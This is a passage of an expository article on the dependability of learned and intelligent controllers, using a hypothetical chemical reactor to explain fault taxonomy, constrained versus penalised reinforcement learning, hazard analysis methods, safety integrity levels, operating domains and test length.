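# Dependability of intelligent control systems: safety, reliability, availability and security as design constraints

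## What does dependability mean for an intelligent controller?

A control system works in a loop to hold a physical process near the state its operators want. A sensor measures the plant, which is the process or machine under control. A controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a command, and an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries it out. The sensor then measures the result. The loop may run once a minute or a thousand times a second. Because each command changes what the sensor reads next, the loop can correct for disturbances nobody foresaw. A bad command also has lasting effects, because the next command has to start from the state the bad one left behind.

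Dependability is the ability of a system to deliver service that its users can justifiably trust. Most industrial controllers compute their commands from a short, fixed formula that an engineer can check on paper. An intelligent controller instead uses a learned model, a knowledge base, fuzzy rules or a planner, usually because the plant is too irregular or too poorly understood for a formula to do well. Trust in such a controller is harder to justify because an engineer cannot check, for example, a network with a hundred thousand trained weights by hand.

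A hypothetical chemical reactor makes its product in one-hour batches. Coolant flowing through a jacket around the vessel removes the heat that the reaction gives off. A neural network reads the temperature once a second and sets the coolant valve anywhere from shut to fully open. Its designers trained it in simulation to make as much product as possible, and a hotter reactor makes more. But the temperature must stay below 150 °C, because above that the reaction produces heat faster than the coolant can remove it, and the vessel may burst.

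### The families of intelligent control

Neural-network control usually has two steps. First, a network learns from recorded commands and measurements to predict how the plant will respond, which engineers call system identification. Then a controller, often a second network, uses the prediction to compute commands. Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries commands, mostly in simulation, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns a state into a command) to favour commands that led to higher rewards. The reactor's controller was trained this way.

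Adaptive control is an older and more limited approach. Its designers know the equations of the plant but not all the numbers in them, such as the mass of a robot's payload, and the controller re-estimates those numbers as it runs. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that the method depends on the equations having the right form, tends to overfit to the latest measurements, and may not converge on the true numbers. They contrast it with robust control, in which engineers design one fixed controller to cope with every disturbance up to a stated size. That guarantee reduces performance, since the controller must always allow for the worst case.

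In the remaining families, people write the knowledge down. A fuzzy controller holds rules such as "if the temperature is high and rising, open the valve wide", where "high" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. It blends the commands of all the rules that apply. An expert system keeps its rules in a rule base, and a separate program, the inference engine, draws conclusions from them. A planner has a model of what each action does and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal.

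Large plants use several of these at once, in layers. An early-1980s version of the Real-time Control System, a reference architecture from what is now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had eight levels, from servo control at the bottom to the whole facility at the top, though engineers built only the lower six. In the invented reactor example, a planner might pick the day's batches, a rule-based supervisor might set a target temperature every few minutes, the learned controller would set the valve every second, and a small circuit inside the valve would correct its position many times a second. Each layer takes its target from the layer above. If the planner sends down a target of 155 °C, the vessel may burst even if every layer below works perfectly.

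Slow layers can also fall behind events. *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (Harper, October 2000) describes robots of the 1960s and 1970s that sensed, updated a symbolic model of their surroundings, made a plan and then acted. They managed in plain rooms with simple blocks. Outdoors, they either stood still while the model and the plan kept changing, or carried out outdated plans and ran into things. Harper preferred roboticist Rodney Brooks's design, in which fast modules each link a stimulus directly to a response, and higher modules override lower ones only when the situation requires it. He suspected the same weakness as in the early robots in a self-steering car that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson had ridden in on a closed highway. The car turned sharply left on a straight road when its vision system detected a shadow about four inches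 wide, and the safety driver had to grab the wheel. Harper's diagnosis is a guess based only on Leveson's letter.

### Five attributes, and security

The vocabulary that engineers use for such troubles took its present form in 2004, when Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, brought five attributes under the one name of dependability:

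- availability, or readiness for correct service: the controller is working when the operators want to start a batch;
- reliability, or continuity of correct service: once a batch has started, the controller keeps working to the end;
- safety, or absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment: the vessel does not burst;
- integrity, or absence of improper alterations: nothing has corrupted the network's weights;
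- maintainability, or ability to undergo repairs and modifications: engineers can replace a sensor or retrain the network.

Security shares integrity and availability with this list and adds confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. A secure system protects all three from unauthorised action.

One controller can be more available than another but less reliable. A controller that drops out for one minute every day is available 99.93% of the time, slightly more than one that fails once a year for nine hours, which is available 99.90% of the time. But the first controller fails every day, and for a reaction that can run away within a minute, that may matter much more than the difference in availability.

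Safety can conflict with availability. A reactor that never starts is safe but never available, and Avižienis and colleagues say that designers have to trade the two attributes against each other. They also hold that no system has any of these attributes absolutely, because some faults are unavoidable. They therefore give a second definition, in which a dependable system is one whose failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. Industrial standards define what is acceptable with safety integrity levels, which are bands of failure probability.

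Cauffriez, Ciccotelli and colleagues (2004) observe in *Design of intelligent distributed control systems* that which dependability attribute comes first depends largely on the plant. They also complain that engineers too often assess dependability only at the end of a design, when a bad result means revising earlier choices. For a learned controller, that can mean new data, a new reward and retraining, which is a good practical reason to treat dependability as a constraint from the start.

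### From fault to failure

The taxonomy distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech mixes up. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. For example, if deposits build up on the reactor's temperature sensor and make it read 8 °C low, the deposits are the fault. The error is that the controller's memory holds 141 °C when the true temperature is 149 °C. The failure occurs when the controller leaves the valve half shut as a result. Many faults never lead to a failure, because a fault can lie dormant for years and a new reading can overwrite an error before it affects the service. When a part does fail, its failure is a fault in the system that contains it, and can lead to further errors and failures there.

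Some failures are harder to detect than others. When a conventional controller loses power, it stops sending output, and a simple timer can detect that. A neural network given an unusual input generally keeps sending valve positions on time and in the right format, but the positions are wrong and nothing signals the error.

Engineers deal with faults in four ways. Prevention keeps them out, for example through care in the choice of training data. Tolerance keeps the system from failing when faults are present, for example by switching to a simpler fallback controller. Removal finds and corrects faults through tests, proofs and retraining. Forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what effects they will have. In the taxonomy, prevention and tolerance provide the trustworthy service, while removal and forecasting provide the grounds for trusting it. Training can produce excellent service,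 but it does not by itself provide grounds for trusting that service.

Trinh, Cürüklü and Ekström, of Mälardalen University, apply the scheme to autonomous robots. They model the time until a failure with an exponential distribution, trace how failures spread through a network model of the robot, look for the parameter settings that make failure least likely, and run several algorithms in parallel so that one can replace another. The exponential distribution is the weak spot because it assumes a constant failure rate. That assumption is fair for electronic parts in mid-life, but a trained neural network fails on particular inputs, so its failure rate depends on the plant's operating point.

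### What is the fault in a network that works as trained?

Now suppose that the sensor is clean, the hardware works and the code has no bugs. One hot August the cooling water arrives at 28 °C, but every simulated batch in training had water at 15 °C. The network sets the valve to the opening that was best for water at 15 °C, and the temperature passes 150 °C. Nothing has broken, and every weight has the value that a correct training run gave it.

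Avižienis and colleagues define failure against the function that a system should perform, not the written specification of that function. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, in which case the specification was at fault. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) applies the same idea to AI services and counts behaviour as a failure if it misses the expected outcome, even when the service is running.

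The fault is harder to locate. A trained network's reward and training data serve as its specification, so the natural candidate is the omission of warm water from them. The taxonomy covers this case, since it lists omissions in the description of the use environment among specification faults. It also has a class for deliberate faults without malice, which are decisions that their makers recognise as bad only after something has gone wrong. Leaving August out to save simulation time would belong to this class.

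This answer is correct but a little too easy, because in hindsight one can find an omission in any training set. Engineers need to be able to say beforehand what the training must cover, so they must state an operating domain, the range of conditions in which they mean the controller to work. If the domain includes water at 28 °C, the training was faulty. If it ends at 20 °C, the fault lies with whoever ran the reactor in August, or with the lack of any safeguard to stop them.

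Such verdicts can differ widely even for a single accident. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in severe weather and ran off the end of the runway. Its wheel brakes and spoilers (panels on the wing that reduce lift and slow the aircraft) would engage only when load sensors registered weight on the wheels. Air traffic control had given the crew the wrong wind, the aircraft came in too fast, and its wings still carried part of its weight. Harper, who worked from press and Internet accounts, thought the braking logic had no flaw and was right to wait, because braking on unevenly loaded wheels might have thrown the aircraft off the side of the runway. Harper therefore attributed the hazard to the environment. Under the 2004 definitions, the accident could equally be attributed to a specification fault, because the function was to stop an aircraft that had landed, and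 weight on the wheels was an inadequate description of landing. Harper also concluded that better decisions reduce the risk only so far if outside disturbances can cause the hazard without any wrong decision, and this holds on either view.

### Limits and penalties

The reactor's designers want a high yield and an intact vessel. Write J(π) for the expected yield of a policy π and C(π) for some measure of danger. The constrained form of the problem is

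maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

and the penalised form is

maximise J(π) − λ C(π).

The constrained form excludes any policy that exceeds the limit d, whatever its yield, whereas the penalised form only weights danger by λ, so a large enough yield can outweigh any amount of danger.

One might think that a well-chosen price comes to the same thing as the limit. Sometimes no such price exists. Suppose that the reactor can run in three ways:

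| Setting | Yield | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 60 | 130 °C |
| Warm | 75 | 148 °C |
| Hot | 100 | 160 °C |

The limit of 150 °C rules out the hot setting, and warm is the better of the other two. If a penalty of λ points of yield for each degree of peak temperature replaces the limit, warm beats cool only if λ is below 15/18 (about 0.83) and beats hot only if λ is above 25/12 (about 2.08). No λ meets both conditions, so the penalty never selects warm. As λ rises past 1.33, the best setting jumps from hot to cool, and the designers get either a dangerous plant or one with a needlessly low yield.

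Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same for a smooth problem: minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead gives x = π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for every c above 1, which meets the limit but gives the worst performance. This failure can arise wherever the trade-off between performance and danger is not convex, and designers cannot assume convexity with deep networks.

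Even when a suitable penalty weight λ exists, finding it is slow. In one of their examples, which required removing half of a network's parameters, the search took seven full training runs, while a method that works with the limit directly can do it in one. Their last objection matters most for safety. Lowering λ has the same effect as raising a limit from 150 °C to 155 °C, but it can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising the limit is visible and someone has to answer for it. Ramirez and colleagues write about deep learning in general rather than control, and they accept penalties for preferences that are negotiable.

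There is still a good case for penalties. If the example above penalized only degrees above 150 °C, instead of every degree, the warm setting would score best at any λ above 2.5. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this sort from their criticism. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study a similar penalty, applied for entering a failure state. They prove that in a plant without randomness, there is always a finite penalty above which the best policy is both safe and optimal for the original task. In practice, designers often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and a very large one chosen as a precaution can disrupt the exploration on which learning depends. The theorem also concerns the optimal policy, which training only approximates.

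### Three kinds of limit

Choosing a limit over a penalty settles little until someone says which quantity to limit. For the reactor the main choices are:

- a limit in every state: the temperature is below 150 °C at every reading;
- a limit on probability: the chance that the temperature reaches 150 °C at any time in a batch is at most δ;
- a limit on expected cost: the average number of seconds per batch at or above 150 °C is at most d.

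*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, most of them variants of these. Brunke and colleagues rank the limit in every state highest, then the limit on probability, and put expected cost and penalties at the bottom, as ways of only encouraging safety. Limiting expected cost is nevertheless one of the most popular choices in reinforcement learning, partly because a cost that adds up over time has the same mathematical structure as a reward.

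A limit on expected cost can permit rare but severe violations. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which complies with a limit of 25. In the reactor, a design could likewise comply even if one batch in ten spent 100 seconds above 150 °C. Rarer violations can be even worse, since overheating for 1,000 seconds in one batch out of a thousand adds only one second to the mean. Methods that adjust λ automatically during training do not solve this problem, because they usually respond to the mean as well.

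Tetteh and Fleming also tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, running each trained policy for 100 episodes. The average cost of the worst ten episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies had also broken the mean limit, so they are poor evidence of how far the worst runs can exceed the budget when the mean is within it. One exception was an algorithm called constrained policy optimisation, which on one task had a mean cost of 19, within the budget of 25, while its worst tenth averaged 139. It also barely did the task, scoring 2.9 where three other algorithms scored about 25. When the researchers tightened the constraints on tasks crowded with hazards, performance collapsed before the worst episodes came within budget. On two simulated running tasks, several methods produced policies that were both safe and capable. How much performance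 is lost by controlling the worst runs evidently depends a good deal on the task.

A limit on the probability of a violation should specify the period it covers. Brunke and colleagues set theirs for each time step. If the reactor had a 0.1% chance of exceeding 150 °C at each of the 3,600 readings in a batch, and the readings were independent, the chance of at least one violation in the batch would be 97%. Readings a second apart are far from independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a limit per step cannot replace a limit per batch.

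The per-batch version is hard to solve directly, as Wachi and colleagues note, and researchers often replace it with a very strict limit on expected cost. This works because the probability of any violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. If the expected number of readings above the limit is at most 0.01 per batch, the probability that a batch has any such reading is at most 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on this principle, and shows that the converse does not hold. A controller that overheats for ten one-second readings in one batch out of 200 meets a 1% limit on probability but fails the substitute, because its expected number of bad readings is 0.05 per batch.

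Budgets suit quantities that accumulate. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty. The reactor's coolant consumption also accumulates, so a budget suits it too. Because a burst vessel is not an accumulating quantity, the designers need a limit in every state to prevent one.

To stay within such a limit, a controller has to act before the plant reaches it. Suppose the reactor is at 147 °C, the temperature is rising by 1 °C a second, and opening the valve takes five seconds to have any effect. The reactor is still within its limit, but nothing can keep it there. Massiani and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A safe controller has to keep the plant inside this set, which is smaller than the set of states within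 the limit. A safety guarantee also holds only under the assumptions in the problem, as Brunke and colleagues stress. A guarantee that assumed water at 15 °C would not have held in August, when the water was warmer.

### Remove it, isolate it, or leave

In the autumn of 2000, members of the University of York's mailing list on safety-critical systems argued over whether anyone could vouch for intelligent controllers. Ken Frith opened the debate by asking how to assure a system that keeps changing itself as it learns (online learning). Harper wrote his paper in reply. He thought formal methods addressed the wrong problem, since they can prove that a program matches its specification but not that the specified behaviour is right for the outside world. To show that, he wanted theories of intelligent behaviour that experiments could refute, but he did not claim to have them yet.

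He passed on advice, which he credited to Frith, Neil Hudson, Mike Ellims and Peter Ladkin, for engineers who had to build AI into a product immediately. The engineers should redesign the system to work without the AI component. If the customer refused, they should isolate the component, or interlock it with conventional parts, on the basis of ordinary hazard analysis. If no reasonable interlock existed, they should withdraw from the project, and cite their professional codes of practice if the customer sued.

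The advice is easy to follow for the reactor. A fixed formula could control the valve, though it would reduce the yield somewhat. Alternatively, the learned controller could keep control of the valve while a separate thermostat, with its own sensor, cuts off the feed early enough for the cooling to take effect. The advice is much harder to follow for a car that steers by camera, because no simple device can detect where the road goes, and stopping suddenly on a highway is itself dangerous. The safety driver served as the interlock in the car that swerved at a shadow.

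## How do hazards become requirements on a controller?

The engineers on the York mailing list wanted to use ordinary hazard analysis to decide how to isolate an AI component. Hazard analysis looks for ways a plant could do harm and produces a list of requirements that the designers must meet. It starts from losses, such as a death or a wrecked building. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) follows a handbook by Leveson and Thomas in not counting conditions of the surroundings, or states the system must be in to do its job, as hazards. For the reactor, the hazard is therefore a temperature of 150 °C or more. Cooling water at 28 °C is a possible cause of the hazard, and a reactor temperature of 145 °C is normal in production.

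After naming a hazard, which is easy, analysts have to find out what could cause it. Four methods are in common use, and each runs into difficulty when the controller is a neural network.

### Deviations and broken parts

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, comes from Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain in the 1960s. A team from several disciplines goes through the plant part by part and applies a standard list of guide words to each quantity. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) takes the method to the control of a dam's spillway gate, where the guide words can describe deviations in sensor readings, control signals and the gate's response. For the reactor's coolant flow, a team might write:

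- NO: the pump has stopped, and the temperature climbs;
- LESS: the network opens the valve too little;
- MORE: the network opens the valve too far, the reaction slows, and unreacted material builds up that may later react all at once;
- REVERSE: coolant drains back out of the jacket;
- OTHER THAN: the water arrives at 28 °C.

The last entry could have prevented the August accident if someone on the team had considered the weather. HAZOP works well for a learned controller when the team asks about the coolant, but less well when it asks about the valve command, because the guide word LESS needs an intended value for comparison. If a formula sets the valve, the team can look up the intended opening for 141 °C and rising, but nobody has written one down for the network.

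Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a plant. Analysts list each part, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure on the plant. These effects can be hard to predict. Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, put 13 realistic faults into a simulation of an electric bicycle and found that the controller's designer had wrongly predicted the effects of five. In one simulation the output of the speed controller froze, and the wheel reached 300 revolutions a minute, when the legal limit of 25 km/h corresponds to about 170. The comparison rests on one designer, who was also a co-author. The controller was a conventional formula, and if its own designer could not foresee these effects, analysts are unlikely to do better with a neural network.

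The simulation tool's fault library included signals that stick, pick up noise, arrive late, change sign or come out too large. These faults can all occur on the wires into and out of the reactor's network, but none of them describes a network that is running normally and opens the valve to 40% when the plant needs 70%. The analysts can add a row for "the network gives a wrong command", but they cannot fill in the effect, because it depends on how wrong the command is, how long it lasts and what the reactor is doing at the time.

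When a controller has few possible outputs, analysts can list each mistake separately. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) ranks misread traffic signs, and reading a limit of 60 km/h as 120 is an obvious candidate for the top rank. A valve has a continuous range of positions, so analysts cannot list every error, and a small error that lasts ten minutes may do more harm than a large one that lasts a second.

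### The right command at the wrong moment

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from commands. Leveson, who developed it, regards an accident as a failure of control, which may happen without any part breaking. The analysts draw the control loops, take each command in turn and ask in which circumstances it would be unsafe. For the command "open the coolant valve fully", the answers might be:

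| How the command can be unsafe | Example in the reactor |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The temperature rises through 145 °C and the valve stays half shut |
| The controller gives it when it should not | The valve opens fully at the start of a batch, and unreacted material builds up |
| It comes too early or too late | The valve opens fully at 147 °C |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The valve closes once the temperature levels off, while much of the material has yet to react |

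The late command is correct and every part is working, but with the earlier rise of 1 °C a second and delay of five seconds, the reactor reaches 152 °C before the cooling begins. The same command at 144 °C would have held it to about 149 °C. The analysts can therefore require the valve to be fully open by 144 °C at that rate of rise. A HAZOP team can add LATE to its guide words, but STPA routinely covers the timing of every command. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with learned parts, also covers commands given in the wrong order. Its examples include a safeguard that acts unsafely, in this case an output check that suppresses correct answers.

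Next, the analysts ask why a controller would give the unsafe command. If the controller uses rules, they can read them. A neural network has no such rules to read, so Senczyszyn and colleagues replaced this step with experiments. They trained a simulated delivery drone by reinforcement learning, divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and tested obstacle avoidance in increasing wind. The drone succeeded every time in still air and at 2.25 m/s, but its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. In still air, replacing the single tree with a cluster of three reduced the success rate to 90%. The researchers had listed late avoidance among the unsafe actions, but they attributed most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength.

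The most useful finding came from the tests in still air with a single tree, where the drone reached its target in all 20 runs but flew closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m. An evaluation that counted only successful missions would have missed this violation. Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions like those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the drone breaking their own requirement in the easiest condition they tried. Their remedy was a penalty for coming too close, rather than a limit, and more training in wind, but they do not report how the retrained drone performed. They acknowledge that the experiments show correlations between conditions and failures, not causes, and may miss rare cases. All the work was in simulation, and they did not run a rival method on the same drone,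 so the claim that their analysis finds what standard evaluations miss rests mostly on the 0.25 m violation.

### Why "wrong command" has no definition

Aviation engineers normally refine requirements on the aircraft into requirements on its systems, and those into requirements on each item, until every piece of software has a complete specification that they can verify it against. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, explain why this process fails for neural networks. Usually only a set of examples defines what the network should do, and they give the right answer only at particular points. Even if engineers had a complete specification, training would not guarantee that the network met it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) also lists the lack of a prior specification as a verification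 problem.

The reactor's network learned from a reward, so there is not even a set of examples showing the correct valve opening. Whether a 60% opening at 141 °C leads to trouble depends on the water, the state of the reaction and what the network does in the following minute.

Engineers can specify how the plant must behave even when they have no specification for the network that controls it. For example, the temperature must stay below 150 °C, whatever the valve does. Clavière and colleagues therefore set no requirements on the network itself and try to prove that the network and the plant together never reach a dangerous state. Alternatively, designers can put the requirement on a part that has a specification, such as a thermostat, but then they need to know how reliable that part has to be.

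### Counting the causes

Fault trees let analysts calculate the probability of an unwanted event from the probabilities of its causes. Analysts put the event at the top and work down to its causes through logic gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if any one of the events below it occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) traces fault trees to Bell Laboratories in 1962 and then to Boeing, and they now have an international standard, IEC 61025.

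Suppose the reactor has two protections. A trip, the separate thermostat described earlier, cuts off the feed before the temperature reaches 150 °C. If the trip fails, a relief valve vents the vessel. The top event is a burst vessel, and below it an AND gate joins three events: the temperature heads for 150 °C, the trip fails, and the relief valve fails. Under the first of these, an OR gate joins several causes, including a stopped pump, a stuck coolant valve and a wrong command from the network. Analysts then look for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. A wrong command, a failed trip and a failed relief valve form one such set. In this tree, no single failure or pair of failures can burst the vessel, a useful result that doesn't depend on any probability estimates.

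To quantify a fault tree, analysts assign each basic event a probability. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) describes the usual calculation, which assumes that basic events are independent and so multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of a cut set. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) warns that the result relies heavily on the failure models of the basic events. Pumps have a good failure model because those of one type wear in much the same way, and maintenance records give a failure rate. A network does not wear. It responds to the same input with the same command in its tenth year as on its first day, including any command that is dangerous.

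Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, nevertheless defines a failure probability for such a network:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs x, 1(x) is 1 if the network's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is how often x occurs. All the randomness comes from the inputs. Suppose that the reactor's network fails in every batch with water at 28 °C or more, and in no other batch. If such a batch comes along once in ten years, the network fails once in ten years. If the river that supplies the water warms up and there is such a batch every year, the failure rate rises tenfold, though nobody has touched the network.

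Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Standard aviation practice includes only hardware failures in these fault trees and controls software through the rigour of its development, so Pai departs from it by including a basic event for "the network performs badly". Pai also corrects an earlier fault tree for the same system, which had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, because an alert can be missing while the whole system is switched on and working.

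The tree allows the system to overlook a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. A network examines 12 successive images, and the system confirms a sign if at least 6 of them show one. Pai derives from this that the network may miss the sign in up to 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in 7 or more of the 12 images is about 5 in 100,000, which is within the target. But successive images are similar, so if low sun hides the sign in one, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, so a 10% miss rate per image means that the system overlooks one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

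Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but says that the calculation only sets requirements and that testing must use realistic sequences of images. That answer is adequate if the tests measure how often the system overlooks a sign. It does not justify the 10% figure, because a network could meet it and still be nearly useless as a safeguard. Pai also leaves out false alarms and similar-looking signs, and says this makes the requirements too optimistic.

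A controller's commands change the plant and so change which inputs it receives next, which is largely untrue of a sign detector. The frequencies P(x) for the reactor's network therefore depend on the network itself, and the plant's old records do not supply them because they were made under a different controller. There is also no agreed right answer for a valve position from which to compute 1(x).

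### Where one in a billion comes from

A tolerable failure rate has to come from somewhere, and the most famous one comes from accident statistics. In civil aviation, any single failure condition that could destroy a large aircraft should have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Harper gives the derivation from the European guidance of the time. Large aircraft had about one fatal accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. If a new aircraft has 100 possible system failures that could each cause such an accident, and each gets an equal share of the risk, then

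10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from a worse record, four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Attributing about a tenth of these to system failures gives a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which regulators tightened to an objective of 10⁻⁷. Dividing by the same 100 gives 10⁻⁹ again. Because the tenth is approximate and the 100 is an assumption, the target is a policy choice only partly based on statistics. It amounts to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight, far longer than any test programme. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European regulator plans to apply the target to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

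Harper's objection concerns the nine in ten accidents that the derivation leaves out, which were caused by human error, severe weather and other outside factors. Leaving them out makes sense if a pilot deals with the outside world and the aircraft's systems only pass on the pilot's commands. But a system that generates its own commands can make mistakes that once only a pilot or an air traffic controller could make. Some of its errors therefore belong among the causes of that 90% of accidents, for which the derivation sets no target.

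Harper doubted that anyone could claim 10⁻⁹ for autonomous behaviour, and suggested setting the target relative to the risk from the surroundings instead. If the surroundings can cause an accident even when the controller decides correctly, it may not be worth reducing the controller's own failures below about a tenth of that outside risk. For example, if bad weather would cause one accident in 10 million hours regardless of the controller, the target for the controller's own errors would be 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is a sensible way to direct effort, but it treats the outside risk as given, when designers partly choose that risk by deciding where and when the machine may operate.

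*System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its general probability requirement because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. The FAA asks instead for particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability. It does not make the comparison with learned controllers, but their failures also depend on circumstances too varied to count, so the same solution would suit them.

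### How reliable must the trip be?

Designers of process plants usually start from the tolerable frequency of one accident and divide the work of preventing it among several protections. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, grades these protections by safety integrity level. Sklyar (2017) explains in *Application of Reliability Theory to Functional Safety of Computer Control Systems* that the measure used for grading depends on how often the protection has to act. It is the average probability of failure on demand for a function that has to act at most once a year, and the frequency of dangerous failures per hour for one that acts more often or continuously.

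| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose that the reactor's owner can tolerate a runaway that bursts the vessel 5 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, or once in 200,000 years. The learned controller fails dangerously once in 10 years, and the relief valve fails once in 100 demands. If p is the trip's probability of failure on demand, then

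0.1 × p × 0.01 ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁶, so p ≤ 5 × 10⁻³.

The trip must therefore meet SIL 2, and to be exact, it needs to be in the better half of the band.

An ordinary thermostat can achieve this. Sklyar gives the probability of failure on demand as λ/(λ + μ), where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go unnoticed and μ is the rate at which engineers find and repair them. If they test the trip once a year, a hidden failure lasts half a year on average, so μ is 2 a year. If the trip has one such failure every 100 years, its probability of failure on demand is 0.01/2.01, or about 5 × 10⁻³.

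The controller's failure rate is the least certain figure. If the controller fails once a year, which a warmer river would be enough to cause, the trip's probability of failure on demand can be no higher than 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. If the controller's makers could claim one failure in 100 years, the limit would be 5 × 10⁻², which is only SIL 1. A SIL 1 trip is cheaper, so there is a commercial reason to be optimistic about the network.

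IEC 61511, the version of the standard for the process industries, limits how reliable designers may assume an ordinary control system to be. According to Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, they may not claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for a system that could start an accident. That is one failure in a little over 11 years, so the reactor's figure of one in 10 years just passes. One in 100 years does not, unless the designers build the controller as a safety system of at least SIL 1. The standard also limits how much protection designers may credit to an ordinary control system. If the pump weakens and the network might save the batch by opening the valve further, Kenexis says designers may count on the network to reduce the risk by a factor of 10 at most, and only if it is independent of whatever started the problem.

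The standard permits a claim that passes this check, but the claim may still be false. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems* calls for support from experience with the system in a similar application, reliability analysis or industry databases. A newly trained network has no such experience and appears in no database, and, as the preceding sections show, reliability analysis can establish little about it. Until someone has demonstrated the controller's failure rate, it is prudent to assume a higher rate than claimed and install a more reliable trip.

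### The operating domain belongs in the requirement

"At most one dangerous failure in 10 years" is an incomplete requirement, because the same network can meet it on one river and break it on another. The requirement also has to state the operating domain. For the reactor it might read:

*With cooling water between 5 and 20 °C, feed of the specified concentration and a working temperature sensor, the controller shall cause at most one dangerous rise in temperature in 10 years of normal production. In any other conditions it shall not control the coolant valve.*

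Pai's formula needs the frequency of each input as well as the range, so the designers should also record how often each input occurs in normal production, for example how many batches run with water at 19 °C and how many at 8 °C. Pai adds that the domain should include abnormal and extreme inputs, and regards failures on slightly disturbed inputs as a sign of a badly defined domain. This standard is demanding because the network must handle every disturbance in the domain.

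Designers are tempted to narrow the operating domain, because a narrow domain makes almost any requirement easy to meet. Senczyszyn and colleagues' drone may fly only in wind up to 4.5 m/s, a gentle breeze, and only around obstacles of the size it encountered in training. These limits are accurate, but a delivery service in a windy forest would get little use from the drone.

The design must also include a way to detect when the plant leaves the domain. The reactor's network reads only the temperature in the vessel, so it does not register warm water until the batch is already too hot. The designers therefore need a thermometer on the water inlet and an interlock that prevents a batch from starting if the water is too warm. The interlock has to act below 20 °C, perhaps at 18 °C, because the water can warm up during the hour-long batch. The reactor will then stand idle for much of the day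 in August, unless the designers also install a fixed formula that can run it on warm water at a lower yield.

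## Can testing show that a learned controller is reliable enough?

The reactor's trip needs to meet only SIL 2 if the learned controller fails dangerously no more than once in 10 years. The most direct way to check that figure is to run the controller and count its dangerous failures. A good controller will have so few that the engineers will probably have to draw their conclusion from a test with none.

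### How long must the test last?

Suppose that a controller fails at a constant average rate λ. The probability that it runs for a time t without failing is e^(−λt). To claim that the true rate is below λ, the engineers need a test so long that a controller as bad as λ would probably have failed during it. If they accept a probability α that such a controller gets through by luck, then

e^(−λt) = α, so t = −ln(α)/λ.

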